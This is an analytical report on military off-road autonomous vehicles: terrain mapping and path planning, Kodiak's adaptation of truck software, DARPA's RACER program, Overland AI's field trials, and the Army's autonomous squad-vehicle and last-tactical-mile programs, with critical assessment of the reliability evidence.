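In October 2026, Miller was optimistic, saying in Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) that if "a Coco robot can make its way and deliver goods", then surely the Army could manage it too. Coco's robots carry takeaway meals along city pavements at about the pace of a jogger. When a robot's software can't handle a situation, the robot can stop and wait for a remote employee, and the worst result is usually that the food arrives cold.

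## Driving without roads: Kodiak's truck software and DARPA's RACER program

Coco's robots drive on flat pavements, but in open country the software has to work out which ground a vehicle can cross. Kodiak AI (Kodiak Robotics until September 2025) wrote its software for freight trucks on highways, then adapted it to a pickup and a tracked military robot. Overland AI grew out of university research for RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a program in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid teams to build software for off-road driving from the start.

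Kodiak's trucks have driven millions of miles, mostly on roads. The RACER teams have reported only a few hundred miles, but they drove them on land where the Army trains. The more useful record for a military buyer depends on how much off-road driving differs from driving on roads.

### From sensor points to a path

Self-driving cars go faster than off-road robots and meet more traffic, but *RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel et al., 2024) points out that a car on a paved road can mostly work out where it can drive by labelling lanes, vehicles and signs. Labels are less useful in a field, where "grass" may mean a lawn or a metre of stalks with a tree stump inside. Whether a vehicle can cross it depends on the ground, the vehicle, its speed and its control software. Detailed maps are also less help, because the ground changes with the seasons and the vehicle may be the first of its kind to go there.

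Off-road software usually starts by building its own map as it drives. Each lidar pulse that hits something gives one point in space, and the software uses the vehicle's estimated motion to line up the points from one scan with those from the next. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) sorts these points into a three-dimensional grid that travels with the vehicle. The grid is 100 metres on each side and 20 metres high, with cells 40 centimetres square and 10 centimetres tall. Camera data go into the same cells, so a cell can record both a height and whether its contents look like leaves. The software can then flatten the grid into a view from above, where each square has a ground elevation, a slope and the height of whatever stands on it.

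Some squares stay empty because something blocked the sensors' view, and ditches are especially hard to see. If a sensor is two metres above the ground and a ditch one metre wide is 20 metres ahead, the line of sight that just clears the near edge drops 10 centimetres for every metre forward, so it hits the far wall 10 centimetres below the top. However deep the ditch is, the sensor detects only that strip of earth, which is one grid cell tall, whereas it can detect the whole face of a boulder at the same distance. Grass along the near edge may hide even the strip.

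Triest and colleagues train a neural network to fill such gaps without human labels. Once a vehicle has driven past a ditch, its sensors have scanned the inside, so the later, fuller map can serve as the correct answer for the earlier one. The network learns what terrain usually lies behind the features the vehicle can see. Its output is still a guess, and it should be less reliable where the landscape differs from the training data.

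Next, the software scores each square by how hard it is to drive across. The older method uses a hand-written formula based on features such as slope, roughness and step height, which *ProTrav* (2026) lists as typical inputs. These formulas work fairly well on bare ground but raise false alarms in vegetation, because metre-high grass has the same shape in the grid as a metre-high wall.

Triest and colleagues learn the costs from human driving instead. Their software takes a 50-metre stretch of recorded driving, plans the lowest-cost path to the point the driver reached, and compares the two paths. It lowers the cost of squares the driver used, raises the cost of squares that only its own path crossed, and repeats this over many recordings. It also learns a maximum speed for each square. The learned costs suit the driver and vehicle in the recordings. A recording of someone steering a light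 buggy around every sapling doesn't show what a tank could flatten, and a driver on a test range has no reason to stay out of an enemy's sight.

The last step is the path. Among the candidates that keep to every square's speed limit, the planner picks the one with the lowest total

J = Σ c(x) + K·d

where c(x) is the cost at each point x along the path, d is the distance still left to the goal at the path's end, and K sets how much progress is worth. A high K pushes the vehicle through rough ground, and a low K makes it readier to take a detour.

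### Three routes and two vehicles

Suppose two vehicles each have to reach a point 40 metres ahead. One is a pickup, and the other is a 12-ton tracked vehicle about six metres long. The straight route goes through 20 metres of tall grass, where the software estimates a 10 percent chance of a hidden ditch. A second route is 44 metres long and has a sapling about five centimetres thick in the way. A third goes around over bare ground and is 70 metres long.

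Each penalty can be expressed in metres of extra driving, using invented figures here. The grass slows the pickup, which counts as 10 metres, but counts as only 2 for the tracked vehicle. A ditch one metre wide would trap the pickup's front wheels and end its trip, which counts as 1,000, while the tracked vehicle would cross it with a jolt that counts as 5. Hitting the sapling could puncture the pickup's radiator or knock a sensor out of line, so it counts as 60, but the tracked vehicle would flatten it with a penalty of 2. The totals include only a tenth of the ditch's penalty because the ditch probably isn't there.

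| Route | Pickup | Tracked vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Through the grass | 40 + 10 + 100 = 150 | 40 + 2 + 0.5 = 42.5 |
| Over the sapling | 44 + 60 = 104 | 44 + 2 = 46 |
| Around, on bare ground | 70 | 70 |

The pickup should drive around the grass and the tracked vehicle should drive straight through it, even if both have the same sensors and build the same map.

The answer also depends on how cautious the software is. The table uses averages, which can hide a rare disaster. Frey and colleagues use conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. If those are the worst tenth, the ditch is there in every case, and the tracked vehicle's route through the grass totals 40 + 2 + 5 = 47. That is one more than the route over the sapling, so the more cautious setting sends the vehicle over the sapling.

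Road software follows a simpler rule than off-road software. In Breaking Defense's *Can the Army's robotics programs build AI the Silicon Valley way?*, Colin Carroll, who worked in government relations at the simulation company Applied Intuition, said that on a road, hitting anything "is a fail", whether a traffic cone or a person. In a tank, he said, "you can hit a tree and just run it over".

Commercial safety evidence depends heavily on the road rule. A robotaxi company can count every contact, on the street or in simulation, as a failure. Off-road, that count is nearly useless, because a tracked vehicle that made no contact all day may have wasted the day on detours. The choice between stopping and driving on also changes. In the Saudi convoy example, H was a single number for the harm from hitting a real obstacle. Off-road, H ranges from almost nothing for grass to the loss of the vehicle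 for a ditch, and it varies by vehicle.

Dropping the rule of stopping for anything in the way also removes an incidental protection for people. A road vehicle that follows the rule will stop for a clump of grass even if it hasn't detected the person lying in it. Software that is allowed to drive through grass needs a separate and very reliable way to detect that person, and highway mileage, however high, is not evidence that it has one.

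### Staying out of sight

The easiest route over the ground may be the one where the enemy has the best view. Breaking Defense explains that a militarily safe path must account for lines of sight from places where an enemy might be. A reconnaissance robot also needs a good view itself, so it must guess where the enemy will appear.

The same sum can include exposure to the enemy. Suppose an enemy might be on a nearby hill, from which 60 metres of the bare route are visible, 40 metres of the sapling route, and only 10 metres of the grass route, which runs through a dip. If each visible metre adds 2 to a route's total, the totals become 170 for the grass, 184 for the saplings and 190 for the bare ground, so the pickup should take the grass and accept a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck. If each visible metre adds only 1, the bare route still has the lowest total. Somebody has to choose that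 number, and the choice depends on intelligence about the enemy that the vehicle's sensors can't supply.

Computing which squares an enemy could see is simple in principle. The software draws a line from each possible enemy position to each square and checks whether the ground in between rises above it. A grid like the one in *TravSUITE* has 62,500 squares seen from above, so 50 enemy positions would require about three million lines, which a modern processor can easily handle. But that grid reaches only 50 metres from the vehicle, and the hill may be two kilometres away, so the planner needs elevation data from another source, such as a satellite survey. Those data may not show a new earth bank or a wood that shells have flattened.

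A mission such as "patrol this area" also has no fixed endpoint, so the vehicle may have to pick new destinations as it goes. Carroll said he knew of no commercial customer who wanted to set off without knowing where the machine would end up, and that "no one's investing commercial dollars in figuring that out". His company was selling software to the Army, which gave him a reason to stress how special the Army's needs were, but the economics support his claim. Caterpillar, John Deere and Komatsu spend heavily on off-road driving, but mine and farm operators know where their machines are going, can grade the track and keep people off it, and gain nothing by hiding a truck. Only armed forces and perhaps a few police agencies would buy software that hides a vehicle, so no civilian fleet is producing evidence on how well it works, and the military would have to pay for both the software and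 the testing.

### Kodiak, from the highway outwards

Kodiak's military work began in 2022 with a three-year Army contract, part of the Pathways project. Kodiak AI says it received about $30 million under the contract. Its first military prototype, a Ford F-150 pickup, followed in December 2023. Truck & Off-Highway Engineering's *Kodiak adapts autonomous tech for military vehicles* (2024) reports that the pickup ran the same software as Kodiak's long-haul trucks.

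The hardware changed more visibly. Kodiak's trucks carry the sensors in pods where the mirrors go. The military version, the DefensePod, is tougher and more compact, has no mirrors and carries a slightly different number of sensors. Kodiak says a technician without special training can swap one in ten minutes. On a low robot, the sensors scan grass from much nearer the ground than they do on a truck cab, and the ditch calculation above gives worse results as the sensor gets lower. Because moving the sensors changes what they detect, detection rates measured on the trucks would have to be measured again.

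Kodiak is most specific about how quickly it adapted its software. Kodiak AI's *Dual-Use Tech Accelerates Military Autonomy Deployment* claims that the company went from highway to off-road driving in two weeks. Staff first drove the route by hand to map it. Engineers changed the localizer (the part that works out where the vehicle is) and taught the software what to treat as lane lines off-road, and within a week it was driving the route in simulation. By the company's account, the vehicle handled narrow bridges, overhanging trees and thick dust on its second autonomous run. Night runs followed a couple of months later.

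That was quick, but software that looks for lane lines needs something like a lane, so the two-week result was probably driving on dirt tracks, which are much closer to a highway than open country is. According to the same article, a military vehicle could drive from satellite images alone, without anyone first driving a dangerous route to collect map data. The first run can't support that claim, because staff had driven the route. Kodiak relies less on detailed maps than many robotaxi companies do, which should help in unmapped places, but it has published no test that isolates the effect.

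Kodiak also changed how its software responds to a fault. Its chief technology officer, Andreas Wendel, told Truck & Off-Highway Engineering that a civilian vehicle can pull over, whereas a military one must stay available for remote operation and might react differently depending on the mission. Commanders can configure the response. This addresses the complaint about trucks that stop under fire, but it complicates the safety case. Kodiak's civilian safety argument covers one set of fault responses, so each new setting needs its own argument, which must also account for a tired officer leaving the previous day's setting on.

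Textron's Ripsaw M3 was a larger step for Kodiak because it was the company's first tracked vehicle and its first with no room for a person. Textron was offering the same model for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, for which the Army planned to use its own software. Roaten's *Textron partners with dual-use AI company for UGV demonstration* reports that the Kodiak work was separate from that program, and that Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, promised more autonomy than following waypoints. Kodiak AI's *Kodiak and Textron Systems Unveil Autonomous RIPSAW M3* claims that the vehicle can drive on highways, on dirt roads and "fully cross-country". For when the software gets stuck, Kodiak added a mode called Assisted Autonomy, in which a remote soldier plans the path while the software keeps its safety controls running. Those controls would have to let the vehicle push through a bush when the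 soldier intends it to.

There is little public evidence of how well Kodiak's software drives off-road. Kodiak lists tests in Californian mountain grassland, Texan desert and Michigan snow, and its results for 2025 mention two Pentagon demonstrations, one in Texas and one in Hawaii. The company gives no off-road distances, average speeds or intervention rates for any of them. Its announcement of the M3 instead cites 3.5 million miles of driving and more than 6,000 freight loads with the same technology, but most of those miles don't show whether the software would detect a ditch.

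Kodiak AI's driverless industrial trucking is closer to military use than the rest of the commercial record. Kodiak's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, reports over 10,700 hours of paid driverless operation by the end of 2025. The company hadn't yet started driverless long-haul service, so the hours come from industrial work, chiefly trucks that the logistics company Atlas Energy Solutions runs in the oil fields of Texas and New Mexico. The unpaved roads, dust and heavy loads resemble those of an Army supply run behind the lines, and nobody sits in the cab to correct mistakes. If Kodiak broke those hours down by road type and intervention, they would be some of the best commercial evidence available for a military truck on a dirt road, though they would not cover a robotic vehicle driving off-road.

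The Marine Corps has since hired Kodiak to put its software on ROGUE-Fires, an uncrewed truck that carries two anti-ship missiles. Forterra had won a contract for the same vehicle a year earlier, according to Breaking Defense's *Kodiak AI lands Marine Corps deal to add driverless tech* (2026). Kodiak planned to have its software on the trucks by early summer 2026 (Defense Daily's *Marines Tap Kodiak AI To Integrate Autonomous Driving Tech With ROGUE-Fires Platform*). With both companies' software on the same model of truck, the Marines could test both on the same course and publish the results, which would be better evidence of how they compare than either company's announcements. Kodiak is also working with General Dynamics Land Systems. Their first joint vehicle is a Ford F-600 truck carrying a microwave weapon for use against drones, according to the companies' statement on ASDNews.

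### RACER, from the desert up

DARPA set up RACER because military off-road driving software had lagged behind software for roads. The program began in 2021 with teams from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. DARPA gave every team the same vehicle, a two-ton Polaris buggy with the same sensors and computers, so differences in performance came mostly from the software. Companies' claims are harder to compare because their hardware differs. About every six months, DARPA brought the teams to a new course.

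RACER's first experiment consisted of more than 40 two-mile runs on six courses, according to Army Technology. The first runs with nobody on board took place in the Mojave Desert, with a safety operator following in another vehicle (DARPA, *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test*, 2023). The fourth experiment was in Texas (DARPA, *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion*, 2024).

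| Experiment | Place | Runs | Distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Fort Irwin, California | over 40 | 2 miles each | not given |
| March 2023 | Fort Irwin, California | over 55 | 4 to 11 miles each, 246 in all | about 25 mph |
| Late 2023 | military training areas, Texas | over 30 | 3 to 10 miles each, over 150 in all | 30 mph |

The top speeds overstate how fast the vehicles usually drove. In March 2023 they covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph. DARPA said the teams had increased their speed while intervening less, but its announcements include neither intervention rates nor results from the program's planned comparison with human drivers. The distances are also short. Even if nothing had gone wrong in the 150 miles driven in Texas, a buyer applying the rule used earlier for fatal crashes could be 95 percent confident only that the software failed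 less than once every 50 miles.

DARPA's Texas experiment is valuable because it directly tested the move from a design domain to an unfamiliar target operating domain, which few commercial companies have done in public. 150 miles of this testing are probably better evidence of how a robot drives in new terrain than Kodiak's 3.5 million miles. The two remaining teams had never driven there and had seen no sensor data from the area. They got no practice before the official courses, though they could improve their software on site during the event. The ground had dense vegetation, creek crossings and ditches behind obstructions, and the vehicles did equally well at night.

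One example of the teams' work is a paper from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in which Frey and colleagues cut the time from sensor reading to traversability map from 500 to 140 milliseconds. At 25 mph, a vehicle travels 5.6 metres in 500 milliseconds and 1.6 metres in 140, so the faster map leaves four more metres for braking. Their network also reduced the squared error in traversability costs by 52 percent compared with the laboratory's existing software. The researchers measured that error against the existing software's own estimates, recomputed using later sensor data. A lower error therefore means closer agreement with those estimates, and if the existing software wrongly rated a slope as safe, the new network could copy the mistake and still score well.

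DARPA wanted a stack that could move to any vehicle with suitable sensors. In Texas, it added a 12-ton tracked vehicle built on Textron's Ripsaw M5, which steers by running one track faster than the other. At first the vehicle only followed set routes, for just over 30 miles. Much of the map-building software should carry over to this vehicle. The scores for how hard terrain is to cross don't, as the sapling and ditch examples show, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's existing software had one particular vehicle's abilities written into its rules. So when DARPA calls a stack portable, it means only that the software can be installed on another vehicle, where earlier test results may not apply.

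Soldiers used the technology in the autumn of 2025. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes engineers at Fort Hood, Texas, pairing the tracked vehicle with a rocket that pulls a line of explosives across a minefield. At Fort Irwin, a cavalry regiment playing the enemy in an exercise sent the buggies on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA says the vehicles did not need GPS or a mapped route. A sergeant called the system "great", but DARPA released no figures from either event.

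The agency also says the teams can retrain the perception software for a new environment in a day instead of weeks. That would be extremely useful to a unit flying to another continent at short notice, but it creates a new version of the software that nobody has tested for long. The same problem arises with overnight changes to the Infantry Squad Vehicle. Moving the data is also difficult. The buggies recorded four terabytes an hour, according to DARPA (2022), or nearly nine gigabits per second. No tactical radio carries that much, so somebody would have to bring the disks back.

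### When the ground is new

Recent research suggests that off-road software still misjudges unfamiliar terrain, both by treating passable ground as blocked and by treating obstacles as passable. *Off-road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), like much work in the field, tested a new method against older ones on a real robot. A method based on the shape of the ground treated grass and bushes as solid and found no way through, while a learned method, WayFASTER, treated a log as drivable. On another course, WayFASTER missed rocks under a layer of leaves and drove into a dead end, and the shape-based method was so cautious that it got stuck too. The new method got past the log in two of three tries. On the third, a wheel struck a tree trunk and the robot lost track of its position. The paper attributes one misjudgement to a lack of similar samples in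 the training data.

Leaves often cover rocks in European woods in October. A vehicle whose model was trained only on summer data could encounter this for the first time on a mission. Deliberate deception by an enemy is a further problem.

Triest and colleagues, two of whom work at Field AI, another company that grew out of RACER research, have made progress on both kinds of mistake. In trials on a real vehicle, filling gaps in the map and allowing for uncertainty together cut navigation errors by 80 percent and raised speed by 5 percent, so the improvement did not come from driving more slowly. An 80 percent cut can still leave too many errors if the starting rate was high, and the researchers warn that many earlier methods rely on data from one robot or one environment and are hard to transfer. *ProTrav* mentions one remedy, a system called METAVerse, which adjusts its model using the vehicle's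 recent experience of the ground. But the vehicle has to drive on new ground before the system can adjust, and a ditch may disable it before then.

Buyers also need to check which part of the stack a test covers. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) reports trials of steering control on a full-size military buggy, on rough ground at about 11 mph. The vehicle's only sensor was a combined satellite-positioning and motion unit accurate to within a few centimetres, and the team had loaded data on the terrain and obstacles beforehand. This set-up is sensible for studying steering, but it provides no evidence about perception, and the satellite signal would be among the first things an enemy jammed.

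### Overland AI at Fort Polk

Overland AI came out of the University of Washington's RACER team and builds its own vehicle, the ULTRA, a small off-roader with a top speed of 35 mph and a payload of 1,000 pounds (Army Times (2025)). In June 2025, soldiers ran 15 missions with two ULTRAs at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri. Soldier Systems Daily's *Overland AI Demonstrates Soldier-Led Autonomy Across Day and Night Operations* (2025), a company release, shows one using a tree line for cover. The soldiers planned those missions, so they may have chosen the cover themselves. DARPA had started working with focus groups of soldiers on tactical route planning during the Texas experiment, but neither DARPA nor Overland seems to have published a test of how well the software hides a vehicle.

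The ULTRA's largest trial came in early 2026, when four of the vehicles joined the 3rd Brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division for a month-long exercise against a live opposing force at Fort Polk, Louisiana. According to Overland's release on ASDNews, the vehicles scouted a route and found obstacles ahead of the objective, which helped the engineers plan how to break through. Three of them covered 12 kilometres to help move a command post. On the best-known mission, one ULTRA carried supplies eight kilometres to a sniper team that had gone 36 hours without food, while a second served as a decoy, an idea the soldiers came up with.

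Overland says the vehicles cut the time needed to distribute supplies on the drop zone by about 50 percent. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, by Marc Dibernardo and Dave Rowland, gives 52 percent. Dibernardo is the senior enlisted soldier in the brigade's support battalion. Axios' *Inside the 82nd Airborne's machine-fueled fight* (2026) gives a similar figure. Its reporter spent two days at Fort Polk and saw the vehicles driving, but the figure came from Lt. Col. Peter Van Howe, who took part. All three figures come from the brigade that used the vehicles or the company that sold them, and nobody independent appears to have measured the result.

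The brigade had no obvious reason to invent a time saving, and officers who disliked the vehicles could have said so. It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from the software. Van Howe said that soldiers had previously collected the bundles by hand, driving a Humvee in the middle of the night. Four extra vehicles would have sped that up even with soldiers driving them. To isolate the software's effect, the brigade would have had to compare the ULTRAs with four more crewed vehicles and count the soldiers each option needed. The main gain may well be in soldiers freed rather than time saved, since a driver who isn't collecting bundles can do something else.

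Dibernardo and Rowland report more than 50 autonomous runs, several of them longer than nine kilometres. They don't say how many runs failed or how often a soldier had to step in. Several people told Axios they had yet to see a vehicle tip over, which is encouraging but very informal evidence. Part of the driving was on unpaved roads around a mock city. Dibernardo and Rowland, who want the Army to buy many more of the vehicles, list heavy woods, mud and deep ruts among the conditions in which performance is still uncertain. Supply vehicles often face these conditions, and wet weather can ruin a good track overnight.

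In June 2026 the Marine Corps ordered about a dozen vehicles from Overland for $20 million. Overland calls it the first production contract of its kind. Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, reports that delivery was to take about nine months and that Overland's chief executive, Byron Boots, would not confirm the model. If the price covers only the vehicles, each costs about $1.7 million, well over twice the Army's limit for its own commercial robot. The vehicles will first carry supplies to the Marines' air-defence vehicles, much the same work as at Fort Polk.

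## The self-driving Infantry Squad Vehicle, 2025 to 2026

Overland designed the ULTRA around its own software, but the Army also wanted to know how quickly a company could automate a vehicle that soldiers already drive, the Infantry Squad Vehicle. GM Defense builds this open, unarmoured truck, which is based on the Chevrolet Colorado, a commercial pickup, and carries nine soldiers and their equipment. The Army first planned to buy 649 of them, but by February 2026 it wanted 11,582 (Hames, 2026, *Army develops ultra-light vehicle for changing battlefields*), so software that could drive this truck could have been used across a very large fleet.

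Early in 2025, senior Army leaders visited Applied Intuition in California and asked it to put commercial technology on a military vehicle quickly. Ten days later, the company delivered a self-driving squad vehicle and a Humvee fitted out as a mobile control post, according to Applied Intuition's *Making Military Vehicles Intelligent* (2025).

### What a conversion involves

The driving software already existed. The ten days went into connecting it to a vehicle it had never driven.

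The software needs actuators, the motors that move the steering and pedals. Some modern vehicles accept steering and braking commands over their internal data network, but engineers need the manufacturer's message formats and permission to use them. Applied Intuition instead installed a robot that turned the steering wheel and pressed the pedals. Such a robot is quick to install and doesn't require changes to the vehicle's own systems, but it can add delay. If the wheel takes 0.3 seconds to follow a command, a vehicle doing 25 mph travels 3.4 metres before it begins to turn. Software designed for a faster response will overcorrect.

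Mounting the sensors was harder than usual because the squad vehicle is a frame of welded pipes with no windshield, roof or body panels. The engineers had to make housings to protect the computers from the weather. After mounting sensors, engineers calibrate them by measuring exactly where each one sits and which way it points. An error of one degree makes an object 30 metres away appear half a metre from its true position, enough to put a tree at the edge of a track in the middle of it. The sensors also have to stay aligned despite vibration and low branches.

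Engineers then tune the software to the vehicle's dynamics. They measure how much braking a given pedal pressure produces, how tightly the vehicle turns at each speed and how it behaves on a slope. These measurements change with the load. If nine soldiers and their kit raise the total weight by half, the same pedal pressure slows the vehicle a third less, and a higher centre of gravity makes it easier to roll over. In ten days, a team can test only a few loads on a few surfaces.

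The vehicle also needs an emergency stop that works when the main computer has crashed, so engineers usually give the stop its own wiring and radio. In a common design, a handset sends a short signal several times a second, and the vehicle brakes if the signal stops. A pedal robot complicates this because its foot may come off the brake if it loses power. Braking when the signal stops is sensible on a test range, but in combat an enemy with a jammer could halt every vehicle within reach, so the Army would have to change the design and test it again.

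### What ten days can establish

Applied Intuition shipped the vehicle to the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division used it for two weeks for tasks and outings including joyrides, supply runs and scouting ahead of a squad. The company's engineers stayed in the field, fixing problems and changing the software throughout. Jason Brown, a general manager at the company, wrote that the soldiers were "becoming more effective each day" (Brown (2025), in *Building for the 10 Day Challenge*).

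The ten days showed that the parts fitted and that the software could drive the vehicle, and the two weeks showed that soldiers could quickly find uses for it. A paper study would not have produced these results. Neither provides much evidence of reliability, because the software's developers were on hand to repair it, and a failure they fixed in an hour might have stranded an ordinary unit.

Ten days is too short to show that driving software meets the Army's reliability target for the crewed vehicle. That target was an average of 1,200 miles between failures serious enough to affect a mission, according to DOT&E's *Infantry Squad Vehicle (ISV)*. By the rule used earlier for fatal crashes, a company would need about 3,600 miles without such a failure to be 95 percent confident that its software met the same standard. At 10 mph, the average speed in DARPA's March 2023 trials, a vehicle driving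 day and night for ten days would cover 2,400 miles. Applied Intuition's engineers spent much of their ten days building the vehicle, and the company gives no mileage or intervention count for the exercise that followed.

### The vehicle underneath

The crewed vehicle fell so far short of that 1,200-mile target that the Army stopped its first reliability test early. Vehicles lost their steering, seat frames cracked and engines overheated. Most failures happened in rugged hills at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and the vehicle did better on flat, wooded ground at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, watched a rifle company use the vehicle at Fort Bragg in August 2021. The soldiers had to slow down in the woods or give up surprise by taking better tracks, and on most missions they failed to avoid detection and ambush. DOT&E concluded that the vehicle worked as a troop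 carrier but was not effective in combat against a near-peer enemy.

An Army product lead, Steve Herrick, replied that nobody had intended the vehicle as "a combat fighting platform" (Breaking Defense's *Army defends new squad vehicle after blistering combat review*). That is a fair answer for a truck that drops soldiers off before the fighting, but a weaker one for a robot that scouts ahead of them.

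GM Defense then made repairs, and the Army drove one vehicle about 5,000 miles between June 2022 and January 2023 to test them. A later DOT&E report, also titled *Infantry Squad Vehicle (ISV)*, found that reliability had improved significantly but did not change the judgement about combat.

These findings matter for automation because the human driver helped compensate for the vehicle's faults. A driver who loses steering feels the wheel go slack and hits the brakes. A robot gripping the wheel would register that the wheel had turned as commanded, and would need to check a motion sensor to detect that the truck was still going straight. The test office also wanted drivers to have extra training to avoid rollovers, and software needs equivalent speed limits for each slope and load. A safety case for the converted vehicle therefore has to cover the truck's failures as well as the software's.

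In the same test, soldiers hid each vehicle near the objective and left its driver there, so a squad of nine attacked with eight. A self-driving vehicle that could hide itself and return when called would free the driver to join the attack.

### Three contracts and a change of vehicle

The $15.5 million contracts of August 2025 were meant to test this idea with several companies at once. The program was to last 16 months, and Scout AI said the Army might eventually buy up to $150 million worth of units (Minadeo, 2025, *Army to put together, test out, autonomous ISVs*).

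Overland brought OverDrive, its off-road software from the RACER program, and a hardware kit called Spark. It planned to give its vehicles to a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division at Fort Polk for six months (Breaking Defense's *Army taps three companies to take ISVs unmanned*). Unlike a two-week exercise, six months would have been long enough to show the effects of changing seasons and of gradual wear on sensors and mounts.

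Forterra was to fit four squad vehicles with AutoDrive, which it sells for many kinds of military vehicle. *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (Ceder, 2026) reports that more than 200 vehicles in active service had AutoDrive by October 2026. With that many in use, Forterra should have found and fixed many of the common software faults, but AutoDrive's steering and braking still need tuning on each new vehicle model.

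Scout AI offered Fury, which uses a large neural network to turn camera images and instructions in words into driving commands. Such a network may cope with situations nobody wrote a rule for, but it is harder to test in parts. Scout's chief executive, Colby Adcock, said in a statement that Minadeo quotes that the award showed the Army's intent to "leapfrog legacy automation systems". Scout also arranged for an outside firm, Edge Case Research, to validate Fury's safety, according to Taylor (2025), in *Army selects three companies for UxS autonomy integration on infantry squad vehicles*.

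Soldiers were to evaluate all three in May 2026. But within a month of the awards, the Army told the companies to choose their own vehicles. A spokesperson cited the "changing technology environment". An anonymous industry official blamed "underlying deficiencies" that made the squad vehicle poorly suited to driving without a crew, along with possible safety risks and the low value of the contracts (Breaking Defense's *Army shaking up new autonomy initiative, pivoting away from ISVs*). The official did not list the deficiencies, but the test office's reports suggest some possibilities.

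Companies that choose their own vehicles can show their software at its best, but the choice undermines the comparison, because a robot may get stuck due to its suspension rather than its software. In December 2025, Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, promised the companies "a fair shake across a bunch of tasks" and also told Breaking Defense that the Army was considering other vendors.

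By August 2026 the Army had gone back to using a single vehicle model, this time the Polaris MRZR Alpha, a light off-road vehicle. Polaris had supplied 12, and companies would install their software on them. Michael Rose, chief technology officer of the Army's autonomy office, wanted "a true head-to-head comparison", according to Breaking Defense's *Army subbing Polaris MRZR unmanned trucks for ISVs* (2026). DARPA had compared its teams the same way, on identical buggies. Rose would not say why the Army had dropped the squad vehicle. All three companies said they were still taking part.

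Neither the Army nor the companies appear to have published results from the May 2026 evaluation, and it is unclear whether it took place as planned. More than a year after the awards, there is still no public answer to the Army's question about how reliable commercial autonomy is. Rose said the squad vehicle could still be a "landing zone" for the software later. The company that does best on the Polaris would then have to calibrate and tune its software for the heavier truck, and the Army could not assume that the companies would rank the same on it.

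### Supplies forward, wounded back

The Army chose a narrower job for its next purchase. In April 2026 it asked industry for a robot to support a rifle platoon over the "last tactical mile", the ground just behind the front line. DefenseScoop's *Army wants unmanned ground vehicle for ‘last tactical mile’* (2026) reports that the vehicle must carry cargo, bring back at least two casualties without worsening their injuries, and navigate without GPS. The notice, which Soldier Systems reproduces, also required teleoperation, so the vehicle would not rely entirely on autonomy.

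The six vendors chosen in August were Forterra, Overland AI, American Rheinmetall, HDT, Maren-Go and Hendrick's Motorsports. Each is to deliver four prototypes, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026). Overland is offering the ULTRA, and American Rheinmetall is offering its Mission Master, a model the Marines already use, with its own Path software. Forterra's entry, the MESA, is a modified Polaris Ranger. The Army is comparing whole products in this program, so a vendor could legitimately win because its vehicle has a better suspension.

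A vehicle carrying casualties may have to drive more gently than one carrying cargo, even on the same track. At 25 mph on loose ground, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 3.5 m/s², a vehicle stops in about 23 metres. If medics want braking no harder than 1.5 m/s² for a patient with a broken spine, it needs about 47 metres. To stop within the original distance, it would have to slow to about 17 mph, which would keep it in view of the enemy for nearly 50% longer. Testing the vehicle on the way forward with cargo therefore does not show that it can safely bring casualties back.

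Adding equipment to the vehicle creates further difficulties. Pat Acox, a vice president at Forterra, told Sanchez (2026), in *Forterra selected for Infantry Last Tactical Mile program*, that a counter-drone system can start exchanging data with a vehicle within a few weeks, but that jamming gear "can blind the vehicle's own navigation and radios". Acox said that getting the counter-drone system and the vehicle to work as one system is "still measured in months of real testing". Acox's remark is more credible because Forterra benefits when the Army buys quickly.

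After a series of demonstrations, the prototypes will go to an Army unit in early 2027 for an operational assessment. John reports that the soldiers' feedback will inform the decision on production. Four vehicles per vendor should be enough to expose common faults and bad ideas, but they will provide little evidence about rare failures, especially if the companies keep changing the software during the assessment.

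### A braking button written overnight

From 27 to 29 October 2025, 37 companies demonstrated their systems alongside armoured platoons at xTech Overwatch, an Army event in Bryan, Texas (Bush Combat Development Complex (2025)). Kodiak's self-driving Ford F-150 drove a closed course of muddy roads and mock villages while soldiers watched video from its five cameras on tablets and phones. The soldiers wanted to slow the truck down for a closer look at possible threats. Kodiak AI's *When Soldiers Ask, We Deliver* describes how engineers wrote a feature overnight that let soldiers control the truck's speed by pressing a button.

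The button is a good argument for putting engineers near soldiers, because engineers in a California office might not have thought of it. But it may also create a risk, even though slowing down is usually safe, because the rest of the software relies on the truck traveling at the speed the planner chose.

Suppose the truck must travel 16 metres to get across a road. At 8 metres per second that takes two seconds, and the planner starts the crossing because the nearest car is four seconds away. A soldier watching a doorway then presses the button, and the truck slows almost at once to 2 metres per second. It now needs nearly eight seconds and is still in the road when the car arrives. In deep mud, pressing the same button could leave the truck without the momentum that the plan relied on to get it through.

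Other faults would be harder to spot. If the brake controller follows whichever command arrived last, a gentle braking command from the button could override an emergency stop. If the radio link drops while the button is down, the truck might crawl until somebody reaches it. Fault-detection software could also mistake the slower-than-planned speed for a failing engine and stop the truck.

Engineers use a procedure called change control to catch such problems. They record the proposed change, work out what it could affect, test those parts, get approval, and keep the previous version ready to restore. For the button, they would test the new code alone, then every function that uses the brakes or depends on speed. They would also do regression testing, which means rerunning old recordings and simulated drives to check that everything that used to work still does. Then the truck would drive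 the course again with a person ready to take over.

Testing every combination of features soon becomes impossible. Ten features that can each be on or off produce 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles that. Engineers therefore need an argument about which features can interact, and a good safety case supplies much of it. If each claim in the safety case lists the software it depends on, engineers who change the speed control can see which claims need new evidence. The claim about how well the cameras detect people probably doesn't need any.

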